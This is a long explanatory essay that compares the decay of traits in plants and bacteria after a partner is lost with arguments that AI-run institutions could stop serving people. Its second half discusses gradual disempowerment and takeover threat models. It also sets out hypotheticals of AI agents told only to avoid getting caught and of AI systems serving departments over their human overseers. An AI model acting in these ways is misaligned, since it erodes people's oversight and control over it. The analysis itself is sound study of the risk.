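The palaeontologist Louis Dollo argued in the nineteenth century that organisms never return exactly to an earlier state. Later biologists turned this into "Dollo's law", which holds that evolution cannot restore a lost complex structure. The genetic reason is that unused genes accumulate damaging mutations. But a single mutation in the DNA that switches a gene on can silence the gene while leaving its protein-coding part intact. A further mutation can then reactivate the gene, as long as the coding part has not been damaged.

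Marshall, Raff and Raff (1994), in *Dollo's law and the death and resurrection of genes*, estimated from the rates at which genes lose information that a silenced gene has a reasonable chance of revival for 0.5 to 6 million years. Jackman, Lynch and Gibert (2025), in *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution*, cite a later, longer estimate, based on duplicate genes, of 8 million years and certainly no more than 16 to 24 million. Shorter stretches of DNA can stay repairable for longer because they have fewer places for damage. Forni and colleagues cite simulations in which the chance of reviving a long gene drops sharply after about a million years, whereas control elements shorter than 100 DNA letters can remain repairable for tens of millions.

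Dolgin reports in *A gene's second coming* that a gene in our own ancestry, IRGM, came back into use after about 25 million years, which is longer than any of the limits for whole genes. The University of Washington, whose researchers led the work, says the revival coincided with the insertion of a retrovirus into the DNA. This case shows that late revival is possible, but it is weak evidence about how often it happens.

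These limits apply only to genes that have no other use. Zebrafish lost the teeth in their mouths at least 50 million years ago but still have teeth in their throats. When Jackman and colleagues used a drug to stop embryos from breaking down retinoic acid, a signalling substance, partly hardened tooth buds formed in the mouth. The necessary genes still worked because zebrafish need them to make throat teeth. Birds have no teeth, and their enamel genes have decayed. Mutant chicken embryos can start to form teeth, but without enamel. Jackman and colleagues conclude that a lost structure can return only if the body still makes a related one.

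The evidence that lost traits have returned in nature is more disputed. Most of it comes from family trees in which a species with the trait sits among relatives without it. Goldberg and Igić (2008), in *On Phylogenetic Tests of Irreversible Evolution*, found that the statistical methods behind such claims have serious flaws and can wrongly reject Dollo's law. Forni and colleagues accept that some claims are doubtful but argue that others, such as the return of wings in stick insects, have held up under newer methods. *Molecular Tooth Decay* covers several mammal lineages that separately lost their teeth or enamel. Once the enamel gene had decayed, it accumulated mutations at the neutral rate, and no lineage regained its enamel.

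Reversal can also be difficult when the genes remain but have taken on a new role. Carleton University's *Backpedalling on backwards evolution* describes a morning glory that changed from blue flowers to red. The red pigment uses the same genes and raw materials as the blue one, so mutations would have to undo the changes in the right order, and the chance of this is close to zero.

The 10,000 years since the megafauna disappeared are only a fiftieth of Marshall and colleagues' lower limit. If a fruit lost its sugar in that time because one gene fell silent, that gene is probably still repairable. If fruits shrank because small-fruited trees became more common, no gene needs repair as long as some trees still carry the variants for larger fruit. A disperser that prefers large fruits could increase fruit size again at the rate given by the breeder's equation. If those variants have disappeared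 from a stand, pollen or seed from another stand could restore them. Without such a source, larger fruit would require new mutations.

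## Measured decay times, from five generations to millions of years

Nobody has measured the fruit of any tree species both before and after the megafauna disappeared, but biologists have followed other traits after the loss of a partner in organisms that breed much faster than trees. Some traits changed within ten generations, while others in the same plants did not change.

### Monkeyflowers without bees

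The yellow monkeyflower (*Mimulus guttatus*), a North American wildflower, relies mainly on bumblebees for pollination. It can also fertilise itself (selfing), but inefficiently, because a gap separates the anthers, which release pollen, from the stigma, which receives it. In "Rapid evolution caused by pollinator loss in *Mimulus guttatus*", Bodbyl-Roels and Kelly (2011) kept two greenhouse populations with bumblebees and two without for five generations. Seed production collapsed in the populations without bees, then recovered as the plants became better at selfing. In her own account of the experiment, Bodbyl says their selfing ability increased tenfold.

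Busch, Bodbyl‐Roels and colleagues (2022), in *Pollinator loss causes rapid adaptive evolution of selfing and dramatically reduces genome‐wide genetic variability*, continued the experiment to nine generations and reported the seed yield of each. In the second generation, plants without bees made about 0.5 milligrams of seed each, and plants with bees made about 10.6. By the fifth, the two populations without bees had recovered to 8.3 and 4.0 milligrams a plant. That recovery probably overstates how much they had evolved, because they had fewer flowering plants in that generation than in any other, so each plant had more room to grow. In the ninth generation they made only 2.4 and 1.6 milligrams a plant, about a sixth of the yield with bees.

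The populations without bees also lost much of their DNA variation, although they contained hundreds of plants. According to simulations by Busch and colleagues, this happens when a few lineages of good selfers replace the rest. Such a population has less variation with which to adapt to the next change, including any return of the bees.

Plants that self-fertilize better can manage without bees, but they may still make the showy flowers that attract them. In the first five generations, the gap between anthers and stigma changed clearly with the treatment, while many other floral traits did not.

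In *Experimental evolution suggests rapid assembly of the ‘selfing syndrome’ from standing variation*, Tusuubira and Kelly (2024) repeated the work with 20 populations over ten generations. They pollinated four populations entirely by hand with pollen from other plants, let eight reproduce only by selfing, and gave eight a mixture of selfing and 10 per cent outcrossing (fertilisation by another plant). The gap between anthers and stigma narrowed by 26 per cent in the selfing populations and by 20 per cent in the mixed ones. The number of seeds set per flower left alone rose from 20.3 to 37.9 in the selfing populations and 32.3 in the mixed ones.

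Flowers were also smaller in the selfing populations, but mostly because the plants were inbred. When Tusuubira and Kelly crossed plants within each population to remove the effects of inbreeding, the difference in flower size between treatments disappeared. Ten generations without pollinators therefore produced no clear sign that selection was shrinking the flower. The comparison could have missed a small effect, because hand pollination on fixed early dates favoured plants that flower quickly, which tend to have small flowers, and so would have made flowers smaller in the outcrossed populations too.

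The outcrossed populations are the clearest example of an unused ability decaying. Only hand-pollinated fruits supplied the next generation, so selfing brought no benefit, and the number of seeds a flower set on its own fell by about half, from 20.3 to 10.3. Tusuubira and Kelly describe this as rapid atrophy. They infer that selfing, which usually produces about 10 per cent of seeds in the wild population, is enough to maintain the ability there. Part of the fall may be due to plant size, since the outcrossed plants also evolved the narrowest leaves, and smaller plants may set fewer seeds.

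### Pansies regrown from old seed

The field pansy (*Viola arvensis*) is an annual weed of European farmland that reproduces partly by selfing. *Ongoing convergent evolution of a selfing syndrome threatens plant–pollinator interactions* (Acoca‐Pidolle, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) compared old and new pansies from four sites in the Paris region. Two botanical conservatories had collected the older seeds between 1992 and 2001, and the researchers gathered seedlings from the same sites in 2021. They raised a generation of both in the same field near Montpellier to remove any effect of seed age, then measured the offspring.

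Acoca-Pidolle reports in *Flowers are letting pollinating insects down* that the modern flowers were 10 per cent smaller, made 20 per cent less nectar and were visited less by bumblebees. In the commentary *Rapid adaptation of Viola arvensis to pollinator declines*, Kelly (2024), one of the monkeyflower researchers, gives the average selfing rate as 54 per cent in the old populations and 82 per cent in the new. These changes took at most 20 to 29 generations, so flower size fell by roughly 0.4 per cent per generation and nectar by about 0.9 per cent.

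Selection is the likely cause. All four populations changed in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance, and three of them had no measured loss of genetic diversity. The direct effect of inbreeding on the flowers was also much smaller than the difference between old and new plants.

Regrown seed can still mislead, because selfed seeds may survive storage less well than outcrossed ones. The old sample would then contain too few selfers and exaggerate the later rise. *Resurrection ecology in Viola arvensis* (Cheptou, Imbert and Thomann, 2022), an earlier pansy study, found that selfing rose from 68 per cent in 1991 to 86 per cent in 2012. According to Botany One's *pansies undergo high speed evolution when pollinators disappear*, Cheptou and colleagues calculated the size of the storage bias for that study and found that it could not explain the whole rise.

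The evidence that the plants changed is stronger than the evidence linking that change to pollinators. Nobody counted the insects in these fields in the 1990s. CNRS's *Wildflowers increasingly doing without insect pollinators* relies on a German study that found a fall of more than 75 per cent in the biomass of flying insects in protected areas over about 30 years. Climate and farming changed in the same period and may also have affected the plants. *Rapid genomic evolution in Brassica rapa with bumblebee selection in experimental evolution* raises the same problem about a similar study of *Adonis annua*, another farmland flower, whose flowering time and reproductive traits changed over 18 years as wild bees declined.

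Parts of the pansy less directly involved in attracting insects changed less. *Evolutionary Footprint*, a 2026 review, reports no detectable change in leaves and other vegetative traits. For *Changes in pollen production, pollen heteromorphism and ovule production with increased selfing*, a follow-up on the same plants, Acoca-Pidolle, Gauthier and Cheptou counted the pollen and ovules of 50 plants per population. Pollen production had not changed, even though a selfing plant needs less pollen because little of it gets lost on the way to a stigma. However, the populations that had already selfed most in the 1990s had the least pollen per ovule, which suggests that pollen production does fall, but more slowly than nectar production.

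These pansies still have some pollinators, and CNRS describes a vicious circle in which a decline in insects leads to less nectar, which reduces insect numbers further. Plants can also respond in the opposite way. Kelly cites a study in which some populations of American morning glories evolved larger flowers and greater rewards over nine years.

In *Real-time divergent evolution in plants driven by pollinators*, Gervasi and Schiestl (2017) grew *Brassica rapa*, a relative of the turnip, for nine generations with either bumblebees or hoverflies, which transfer its pollen less well. The hoverfly plants became shorter, gave off less of some scents and became better at selfing. Their nectar and flower size did not change, and in this respect they resemble the monkeyflowers more than the pansies.

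### A palm without toucans

The juçara palm (*Euterpe edulis*) grows in Brazil's Atlantic forest, where birds swallow its fruits and later drop the seeds. Toucans and large cotingas can swallow the biggest fruits. In many small forest remnants, hunting and clearance have left only smaller birds, mainly thrushes, which rarely disperse seeds more than 12 millimetres across.

In *Functional extinction of birds drives rapid evolutionary changes in seed size* (2013), Mauro Galetti and colleagues compared 22 populations of the palm, seven of them in forests that had lost the large birds. About 32 per cent of the seeds were wider than 12 millimetres in forests that still had these birds, but none were that wide in forests without them. The presence or absence of large birds accounted for about 34 per cent of the variation in seed size, and none of 13 measures of climate, soil, terrain and forest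 cover explained it better.

No one observed the seeds shrinking, so Galetti and colleagues used the breeder's equation to estimate how long the change would take. They found that 75 years could be enough. Coffee planters began clearing much of this forest in the 1800s, which left enough time for the change. A palm that takes several years to start fruiting would have had perhaps a dozen generations at most. The estimate assumes that the differences between palms are largely heritable. But the team compared seeds from wild trees, so poor growing conditions in small forest remnants could explain part of the difference. Raising palms from both kinds of forest side by side would show how much.

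The change also harms the palm, because smaller seeds dry out more easily and produce smaller seedlings. They spread anyway because a thrush can carry them away from the parent palm.

### Islands without ants or cuckoos

Many *Cecropia* trees of the American tropics house *Azteca* ants in their hollow stems. Pads at the base of each leaf produce small white food bodies rich in glycogen, a carbohydrate that animals normally make and plants do not. The ants eat the food bodies and attack leaf-eating insects and climbing vines. In 1973 Janzen described *Cecropia* trees on Caribbean islands that had none of these ants and made few or no food bodies. Fred Rickson examined trees from several islands in 1977 and found the loss at different stages, with some trees keeping part of the apparatus.

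This is a closer parallel to uneaten fruit than the flowers are, because the food bodies are food for a partner that is completely absent. The trees still have hollow stems, which may be useful to a fast-growing tree even without ants. Nobody knows when the ancestors of the island trees arrived, so the decay could have taken hundreds of generations or many thousands. Botanists now place many of the island trees in a separate species, so some of the difference between island and mainland trees may predate the absence of ants.

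Village weaverbirds offer better dates, but for the decay of a defence against an enemy. In Africa, cuckoos lay eggs that mimic the weavers' own, and a female weaver spots a foreign egg more easily if her own eggs look alike and differ from those of other females. People took the birds to Hispaniola in the eighteenth century and to Mauritius in 1886, and neither island has a cuckoo that mimics their eggs. When David Lahti reported in 2005 that the eggs on these islands had become less distinctive and less uniform, the birds had been on Mauritius for little more than a century and on Hispaniola for somewhat over two. Because the weavers gained nothing from the cuckoos, the case does not show how fast a service to a partner decays.

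### Bacteria with one kind of food

Since 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with glucose as their main food, so their ability to use other sugars has been idle. The bacteria divide about six or seven times a day. The experiment involves no mutualistic partner, but it lets researchers separate the effects of neutral mutation from those of selection against a useless trait.

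All twelve populations lost the ability to use ribose, a sugar, within 2,000 generations, or about ten months. In 2001, Vaughn Cooper and colleagues traced the losses to deletions in the genes for ribose use. The trait disappeared quickly because these deletions arise unusually often and bacteria that carry one grow 1 to 2 per cent better on glucose.

The causes of the other losses are less certain. In 2000 Cooper and Lenski examined the populations after 20,000 generations. If neutral mutations had caused most of the decay, populations with unusually high mutation rates should have lost more functions. They had not lost significantly more, and most losses occurred early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest, which indicated that selection was responsible. In 2014 Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx reached a different conclusion after examining the populations at 50,000 generations. They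 measured growth directly, whereas the earlier study had measured respiration, and found far fewer losses, concentrated in the populations with high mutation rates.

Leiby and Marx's measurement is closer to what matters for survival, so their result deserves more weight. It suggests that many unused abilities can last for tens of thousands of generations at normal mutation rates, while the few that slow growth disappear early.

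### Genes for a fungal partner

Most land plants exchange sugar for minerals with fungi that live in their roots. The lineage that includes cabbages and the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis* stopped doing so tens of millions of years ago. In 2014 Pierre-Marc Delaux and colleagues found that this lineage had also lost many of the genes that other plants use in the partnership. Four other lineages that had separately lost the partnership showed the same pattern.

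The repeated loss of the same genes is strong evidence that the partnership had maintained them, but it does not show how long they lasted after the partnership ended. The genomes come from living plants, so a gene lost after one million years cannot be distinguished from one lost after 40 million. The order of events is also uncertain, since a mutation in one of these genes may have ended the partnership. And selection may have helped remove the genes, because some disease organisms can use parts of the same machinery to enter a root.

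### What sets the pace

Generation length explains much of the variation in decay times when they are measured in years. Two thousand generations take ten months in Lenski's flasks and would take 100,000 to 200,000 years in a tree with a generation of 50 to 100 years. But generation length cannot explain why monkeyflowers changed in ten generations while bacteria took up to 2,000 to lose the ability to use ribose, or why a pansy came to produce less nectar but not less pollen.

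Standing variation, the heritable differences already present in a population, accounts for more of this. Tusuubira and Kelly founded their populations from 124 inbred lines taken from one wild population, so they already included plants with narrow gaps between anthers and stigma. Lenski founded each of his from a single cell, so every useful change required a new mutation. The two experiments also differ in how strongly selection acted, so the comparison is rough. Better evidence comes from a Californian monkeyflower population that already reproduces mainly by selfing. *Weak response to selection on stigma-anther distance in a primarily selfing population* reports that it had only 33 per cent less variation across its genome than a more outcrossing population, yet five generations of artificial selection on the gap had little effect. A population can evidently have little variation in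 one trait while keeping plenty overall.

A trait's burden also affects how quickly it decays, but is a poor predictor on its own. Nectar and pollen both use resources, yet only nectar decreased in the pansies. Losing the ribose genes gave bacteria an advantage of 1 to 2 per cent, and all twelve populations lost them, but selection that weak would hardly show over 20 or 30 generations.

In nearly all the fast cases in nature and the greenhouse, the plants also already had an alternative to the partner. Monkeyflowers, pansies and *Brassica rapa* could all fertilise themselves to some extent before their pollinators declined, and thrushes were already eating the palm's smaller fruits. In each case a slight change in the trait immediately increased the number of surviving seeds, which selects for the change much more strongly than saving sugar would. Where no alternative exists, losing a partner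 may even strengthen the trait. Acoca-Pidolle and colleagues note that plants unable to fertilise themselves may be selected to attract the remaining pollinators more strongly, though this can only happen while some pollinators are left.

Being able to reproduce without the partner does not guarantee fast decay either. *Evolution of selfing syndrome and its influence on genetic diversity and inbreeding* cites the Spanish toadflax *Linaria cavanillesii*, in which some plants have evolved to fertilise themselves and set more seed without pollinators, but have kept the same flower shape. The monkeyflowers also became better at selfing before selection had clearly reduced their flowers. In the pansies, the flower and the selfing rate changed over the same 20 to 29 years, but they were sampled at only two dates, so it is unclear which changed first.

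No experiment has varied burden, standing variation and rival strategies separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. The evidence suggests that change within a few dozen generations depends on standing variation and rival strategies. If so, large fruits should decay slowly in stands where no animal carries the seeds, because a slightly smaller jícaro is no more likely to be carried away than a large one. If jícaro fruit had instead shrunk as fast as the pansy's flowers, it would have been a little over half its original size after 150 generations.

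### Cases that nobody can measure

The record is also biased towards traits and populations that survived. A trait that vanished completely usually leaves nothing to measure unless a relative still has it or remnants of its genes persist. Populations that failed to adapt have died out, and a botanist who returns to old collecting sites can only compare those where the plant still grows. The greenhouse experiments did not capture this risk, because Busch and colleagues sowed the same mass of seed for every population in a given generation. A population whose seed yield fell by 95 per cent therefore started the next generation with as much seed as the others. In a field with competitors, it might have disappeared.

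Researchers also tend to choose annual plants with variable flowers, because these are likely to change before a grant ends. Long-lasting traits are hard to interpret because they may have been useful throughout. Onstein and colleagues infer that a few palm lineages, including *Raphia*, have kept large fruits for about 110 million years, but animals may have dispersed the fruits for most of that time.

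The periods in the table below therefore mean different things. For the experiments and the pansies, the period is the time within which researchers know the change took place. For the ants and the root fungi, it is the time since the partnership ended, which is only an upper limit on how long the decay took.

| Partner lost | Trait | Generations or time | Change | Likely driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
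| Bumblebees (monkeyflower) | Gap between anthers and stigma | 10 generations | 26 per cent narrower | Selection for selfing, using standing variation |
| Bumblebees (monkeyflower) | Flower size | 10 generations | No clear change once inbreeding is removed | None detected |
| None; selfing made useless (monkeyflower) | Seeds set by selfing | 10 generations | Down by half | Standing variation; perhaps a side effect of smaller plants |
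| Bumblebees, replaced by hoverflies (*Brassica rapa*) | Scent; nectar | 9 generations | Some scents weaker; nectar unchanged | Selection by a poorer pollinator |
| Some wild pollinators (field pansy) | Nectar; flower size | At most 20–29 generations | Down 20 per cent; down 10 per cent | Selection, probably from pollinator decline |
| Some wild pollinators (field pansy) | Pollen and ovule numbers | At most 20–29 generations | None detected | None detected |
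| Toucans and other large birds (juçara palm) | Seed width | Perhaps a dozen generations; 75 years in a model | Seeds over 12 mm missing | Selection by small birds |
| None; cuckoos were an enemy (village weaver) | Distinctive, uniform eggs | Just over 100 to somewhat over 200 years | Less distinctive and less uniform | Relaxed selection, perhaps with some selection against the trait |
| None; unused food source (*E. coli*) | Use of ribose | Up to 2,000 generations | Lost in all 12 populations | Frequent deletions with a 1–2 per cent advantage |
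| *Azteca* ants (*Cecropia*) | Food bodies | Unknown | Reduced or absent | Probably selection against waste |
| Root fungi (*Arabidopsis* and others) | Symbiosis genes | Tens of millions of years at most | Many genes missing | Mutation, possibly helped by selection |

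## The case that service would end once humans were not needed

Biologists have observed monkeyflowers losing their bees, but no one has yet seen an institution that no longer needs people at all. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) therefore start with present-day economies, states and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people because they have always depended on people to keep running, and that this service would lose its main support if AI systems took over the work.

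Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that people influence such systems. People act deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because a state funded by taxes benefits from healthy and skilled taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. In the terms used in earlier sections, an institution's dependence on people is the selection that maintains its services.

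### Economies, states and cultures

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of it for more than a century. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. An AI system that did almost all mental work better and more cheaply would leave workers little else to do for pay. Wages would shrink, and so would the spending that now guides what firms produce.

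Firms could bring this about without anyone wanting it. An AI worker can be copied for the price of the computing power, never rests, and requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. A firm that insisted on human oversight would be slower than its rivals. People and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make human workers less useful even sooner.

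Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay well off through investments or state benefits but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more severe outcome, "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Under the milder outcome, services could continue for a long time even as people lose control.

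States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this reliance made states more responsive to their citizens. Governments that needed a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. If taxes on AI profits paid for the state and AI systems ran its surveillance, weapons and offices, rulers would have less to fear from neglecting the population.

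The argument about culture is closer to biology. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as spreading from person to person. Some spread by benefiting their hosts, as mutualists do, and others by exploiting them, as parasites do. Until now, every idea has needed human attention to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers eventually lost the people it depended on. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another.

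The example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of instructions can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. The case shows that a machine can easily reproduce a cultural pattern. But people posted the conversations because Sydney amused or alarmed them, so the case is weak evidence about a culture that no longer needs a human audience.

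### How losses could spread

If firms stopped paying people, a government could tax the firms and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be stable. People would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer need their taxes, which would leave them in a weak political position.

Firms could also use their growing wealth to weaken the rules meant to restrain them. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes towards smoking. An AI company that wanted fewer limits on automation could do the same, and each success would give it more money for the next campaign. Governments would have their own reason to automate, because they compete with each other.

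The same links that would spread a decline can also spread protection. Voters who still control a government can protect wages, and people with secure wages can pay for independent newspapers and political campaigns. The decline would begin only if at least one of the three systems started failing people while the other two were too weak or too slow to correct it.

### Whether rules can hold without need

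The argument depends most on the premise that explicit rules will not hold for long unless institutions also need the people the rules protect. If that premise were false, the loss of jobs and taxes would still be a serious problem, but voters could solve it by passing laws.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the rules to weaken gradually. They imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing law means. Elections would continue, but votes would have little effect on what the state does. The remedies they discuss include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because each one sacrifices some profit or efficiency, and the greater the sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade the rule. A country with strict rules might also fall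 behind one without them.

The historical evidence shows that states' need for people helped to create rights, but not that rights cannot survive without that need. Courts, habit or a widespread belief in fairness may now maintain rights that people won because a king needed soldiers, just as squirrels may now maintain the jícaro's hard shell. But those courts and beliefs have only ever operated in states that also needed people, so their record cannot show that they would be enough on their own.

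*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, takes the opposite view. It expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and suggests redistribution for those who lose their jobs. That may be right, but the dispute is over whether their votes would still have force.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much safeguards would help. Without them, people's capacity to challenge AI-made decisions falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Two safeguards, a formal way to contest decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. The simulation shows what would follow if its premise were true, but its figures are weak evidence because Sahoo built the model around the feedback he wanted to demonstrate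 and did not derive the decline from the record of real institutions.

### States that live on oil

Some states already depend less on their citizens than others do. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on its people's work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that advanced AI would put governments and companies everywhere in a similar position.

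Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people partly because people produce taxes or profits, and partly because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that earns its money from oil has little financial reason to build schools, since better-educated citizens would add little to its income. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect. Parents might still prefer human teachers for their children, for example, but the state would no longer gain by paying those teachers.

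But oil states do not all treat their people alike. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource incomes of slightly above 8,000 dollars per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained extremely poor. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, therefore goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

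Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Where a revolt seemed likely, the ruler had reason to buy support with public services. Drago and Laine accept this explanation for Oman but do not find it reassuring. A ruler who pays for services out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and AI-run surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolts much easier to defeat.

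Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine, because it combines oil wealth with some of the best living standards in the world. Its state fund, which invests the oil income, holds more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars per person. They answer that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable, mostly honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They conclude that good institutions can overcome the incentive, but that few countries have them and they are difficult to build quickly.

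This answer is an important concession, because if institutions built beforehand can keep a government serving its citizens after it finds another source of income, then rules do not depend entirely on financial need. Many rich democracies are now in roughly the position Norway was in before oil.

Norway's government still needs its people. Oil supplies only about 30 per cent of its revenue, and the country needs workers to staff its hospitals, army and oil platforms. Oil will also run out one day, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine point out that AI has no such limit. The comparison with oil states is good evidence that a weaker need for people can lead to neglect but does not have to. It does not show how a state behaves when that need is close to zero.

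### What competition would remove

Even an institution that wanted to keep serving people might lose out to rivals that did not. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more generally that competition favours "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. He imagines one company that tells its AI agents never to break the law and another that tells them only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them.

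The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that selection requires: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or reproduction, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, since companies will use many different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that do best.

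Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, which describes how selection changes an average in any population:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

For an institution, *z* could be the share of its income spent on people it does not need, and *w* the factor by which the institution grows in a year. A bar marks an average. The first term is negative if institutions that spend more on these people grow more slowly. The second term covers policy changes within each institution, giving more weight to institutions that grow faster.

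Services to people can decline without anyone deciding to end them. In an invented example, half of a group of equally large firms spend 10 per cent of their income on such services and grow by 2 per cent a year, while the rest spend nothing on them and grow by 4 per cent. The average share spent on people, weighted by the firms' size, falls from 5 per cent to about 4.95 per cent in the first year, although no firm has changed its policy.

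The equation also shows when competition would not reduce service. If a law made every firm spend the same share and all of them obeyed, selection would have no variation to act on. If one firm dominated, it would have no rivals to lose to. And if people still chose which firms to buy from, serving them well could help a firm grow. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which was once the dominant web browser. People stopped using it as it became slow and unreliable, and its rivals copied Google's Chrome.

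Lewontin's three conditions are therefore not enough to show that AI-run institutions would stop serving people. Service must also use up an institution's resources and bring nothing in return, as Kulveit and colleagues predict it will. Their argument explains why selection would work against service, and Hendrycks explains how that selection would affect even institutions whose leaders did not want to abandon anyone.

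Hendrycks expects rapid change, because selection depends on the number of generations and AI systems could go through many in a few minutes. But an institution's policies need not change every time someone updates its software. He also accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition from taking hold, though its scale would have to be unprecedented.

### Who would lose, and who would resist

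*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described very rough online essay, accepts much of this argument but disputes its conclusion. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. The essay sees a real danger that wealth and power will end up with a few people, but no good reason why those few would lose control too. Only a small number of people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and with reliable AI advisers to warn them, they should be able to agree on limits before competition ruins them all. The essay's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what their users want, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

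Defenders of the argument reply that the people at the top may not be in charge. An AI system that works for a government department might serve the department's interests over those of any minister. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer decides how to spend it. A critic responds that English kings lost power through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor model for a quiet, gradual loss of power. Defenders also suggest that some leaders would knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a century and left AI systems in control afterwards.

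This dispute matters less for most people than it may seem. If a few hundred owners keep control of AI-run institutions, those institutions still serve the owners, but everyone else depends on the owners' goodwill. Continued service to the owners therefore doesn't show that hospitals and schools would stay open for the rest of the population.

People might also resist before that point. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that speeds the decline but not feedback that would slow it. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly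 skilled, which may make them better at organising.

He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has long protected workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the country's economy, so neither has to adopt AI the way the United States does. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition punishes countries that hold back. Nobody knows how strong that pressure would be, and both sides rely mostly on historical examples.

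Resistance is more likely to work if it comes early. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and it would achieve little if the employer could replace them within a day. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. His objection is therefore strongest for the years before institutions stop needing people, when protest could still secure rules. It is much weaker for the years afterwards, when Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to be able to stop unrest before it grows.

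Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who hand decisions to AI systems are not necessarily powerless, because they may keep the right to take those decisions back and the means to replace the systems. They are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic way to restore their influence. Evidence that companies are delegating more work supports only the first step. The later steps need their own evidence, such as a public body that tried to replace its AI system and found that nobody could do the work any more.

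### How much institutions still need people

None of these arguments depends on institutions having already stopped needing people. Kulveit and colleagues cite US figures on pay and consumer spending from an economy that still runs mainly on human work and purchases.

Such totals do not show who makes the decisions, so Kulveit and colleagues also propose more direct measures of people's control. These include the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. For states, they suggest measuring how complex new laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

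The number of people still in work could be a misleading measure of their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems working alone. If such teams outperform unaided workers but produce results that no longer reflect their human members' values, people could lose influence while employment stays high. The study also notes that following an AI system's advice is not necessarily a sign of lost influence, since a person may have good reasons to accept it.

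Government revenue may be a better early sign of the change that Drago and Laine predict. They report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil provides about 75 per cent of the Saudi government's revenue. If taxes on AI companies supplied as large a share elsewhere, governments would lose much of their financial reason to invest in their citizens. This has not happened, so the argument is a prediction about institutions that do not yet exist.

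## How long service without need might last

If institutions serve people only because they need people, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the service could still outlast the need. Some trees have kept making fruit for about 10,000 years since the largest animals that spread their seeds died out. Whether institutions would also serve people long after the need ended depends on how closely they resemble these trees.

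### Trees and institutions

The comparison treats the institution as a tree, its services as fruit and people as seed dispersers, and it works well for costs. An institution cannot spend the same money on a free clinic and on computing power, just as a tree cannot put the same sugar into both pulp and roots.

The analogy with plants works less well for the partner, because people would still be there after the institution stopped needing them. Patients would still visit a clinic that gained nothing from their health, and they would notice if the service got worse. Treating them would also cost far more than running an empty clinic. Inertia should therefore protect a rarely used right better than one that millions use every day. An obsolete law can stay on the books for centuries because keeping it costs almost nothing.

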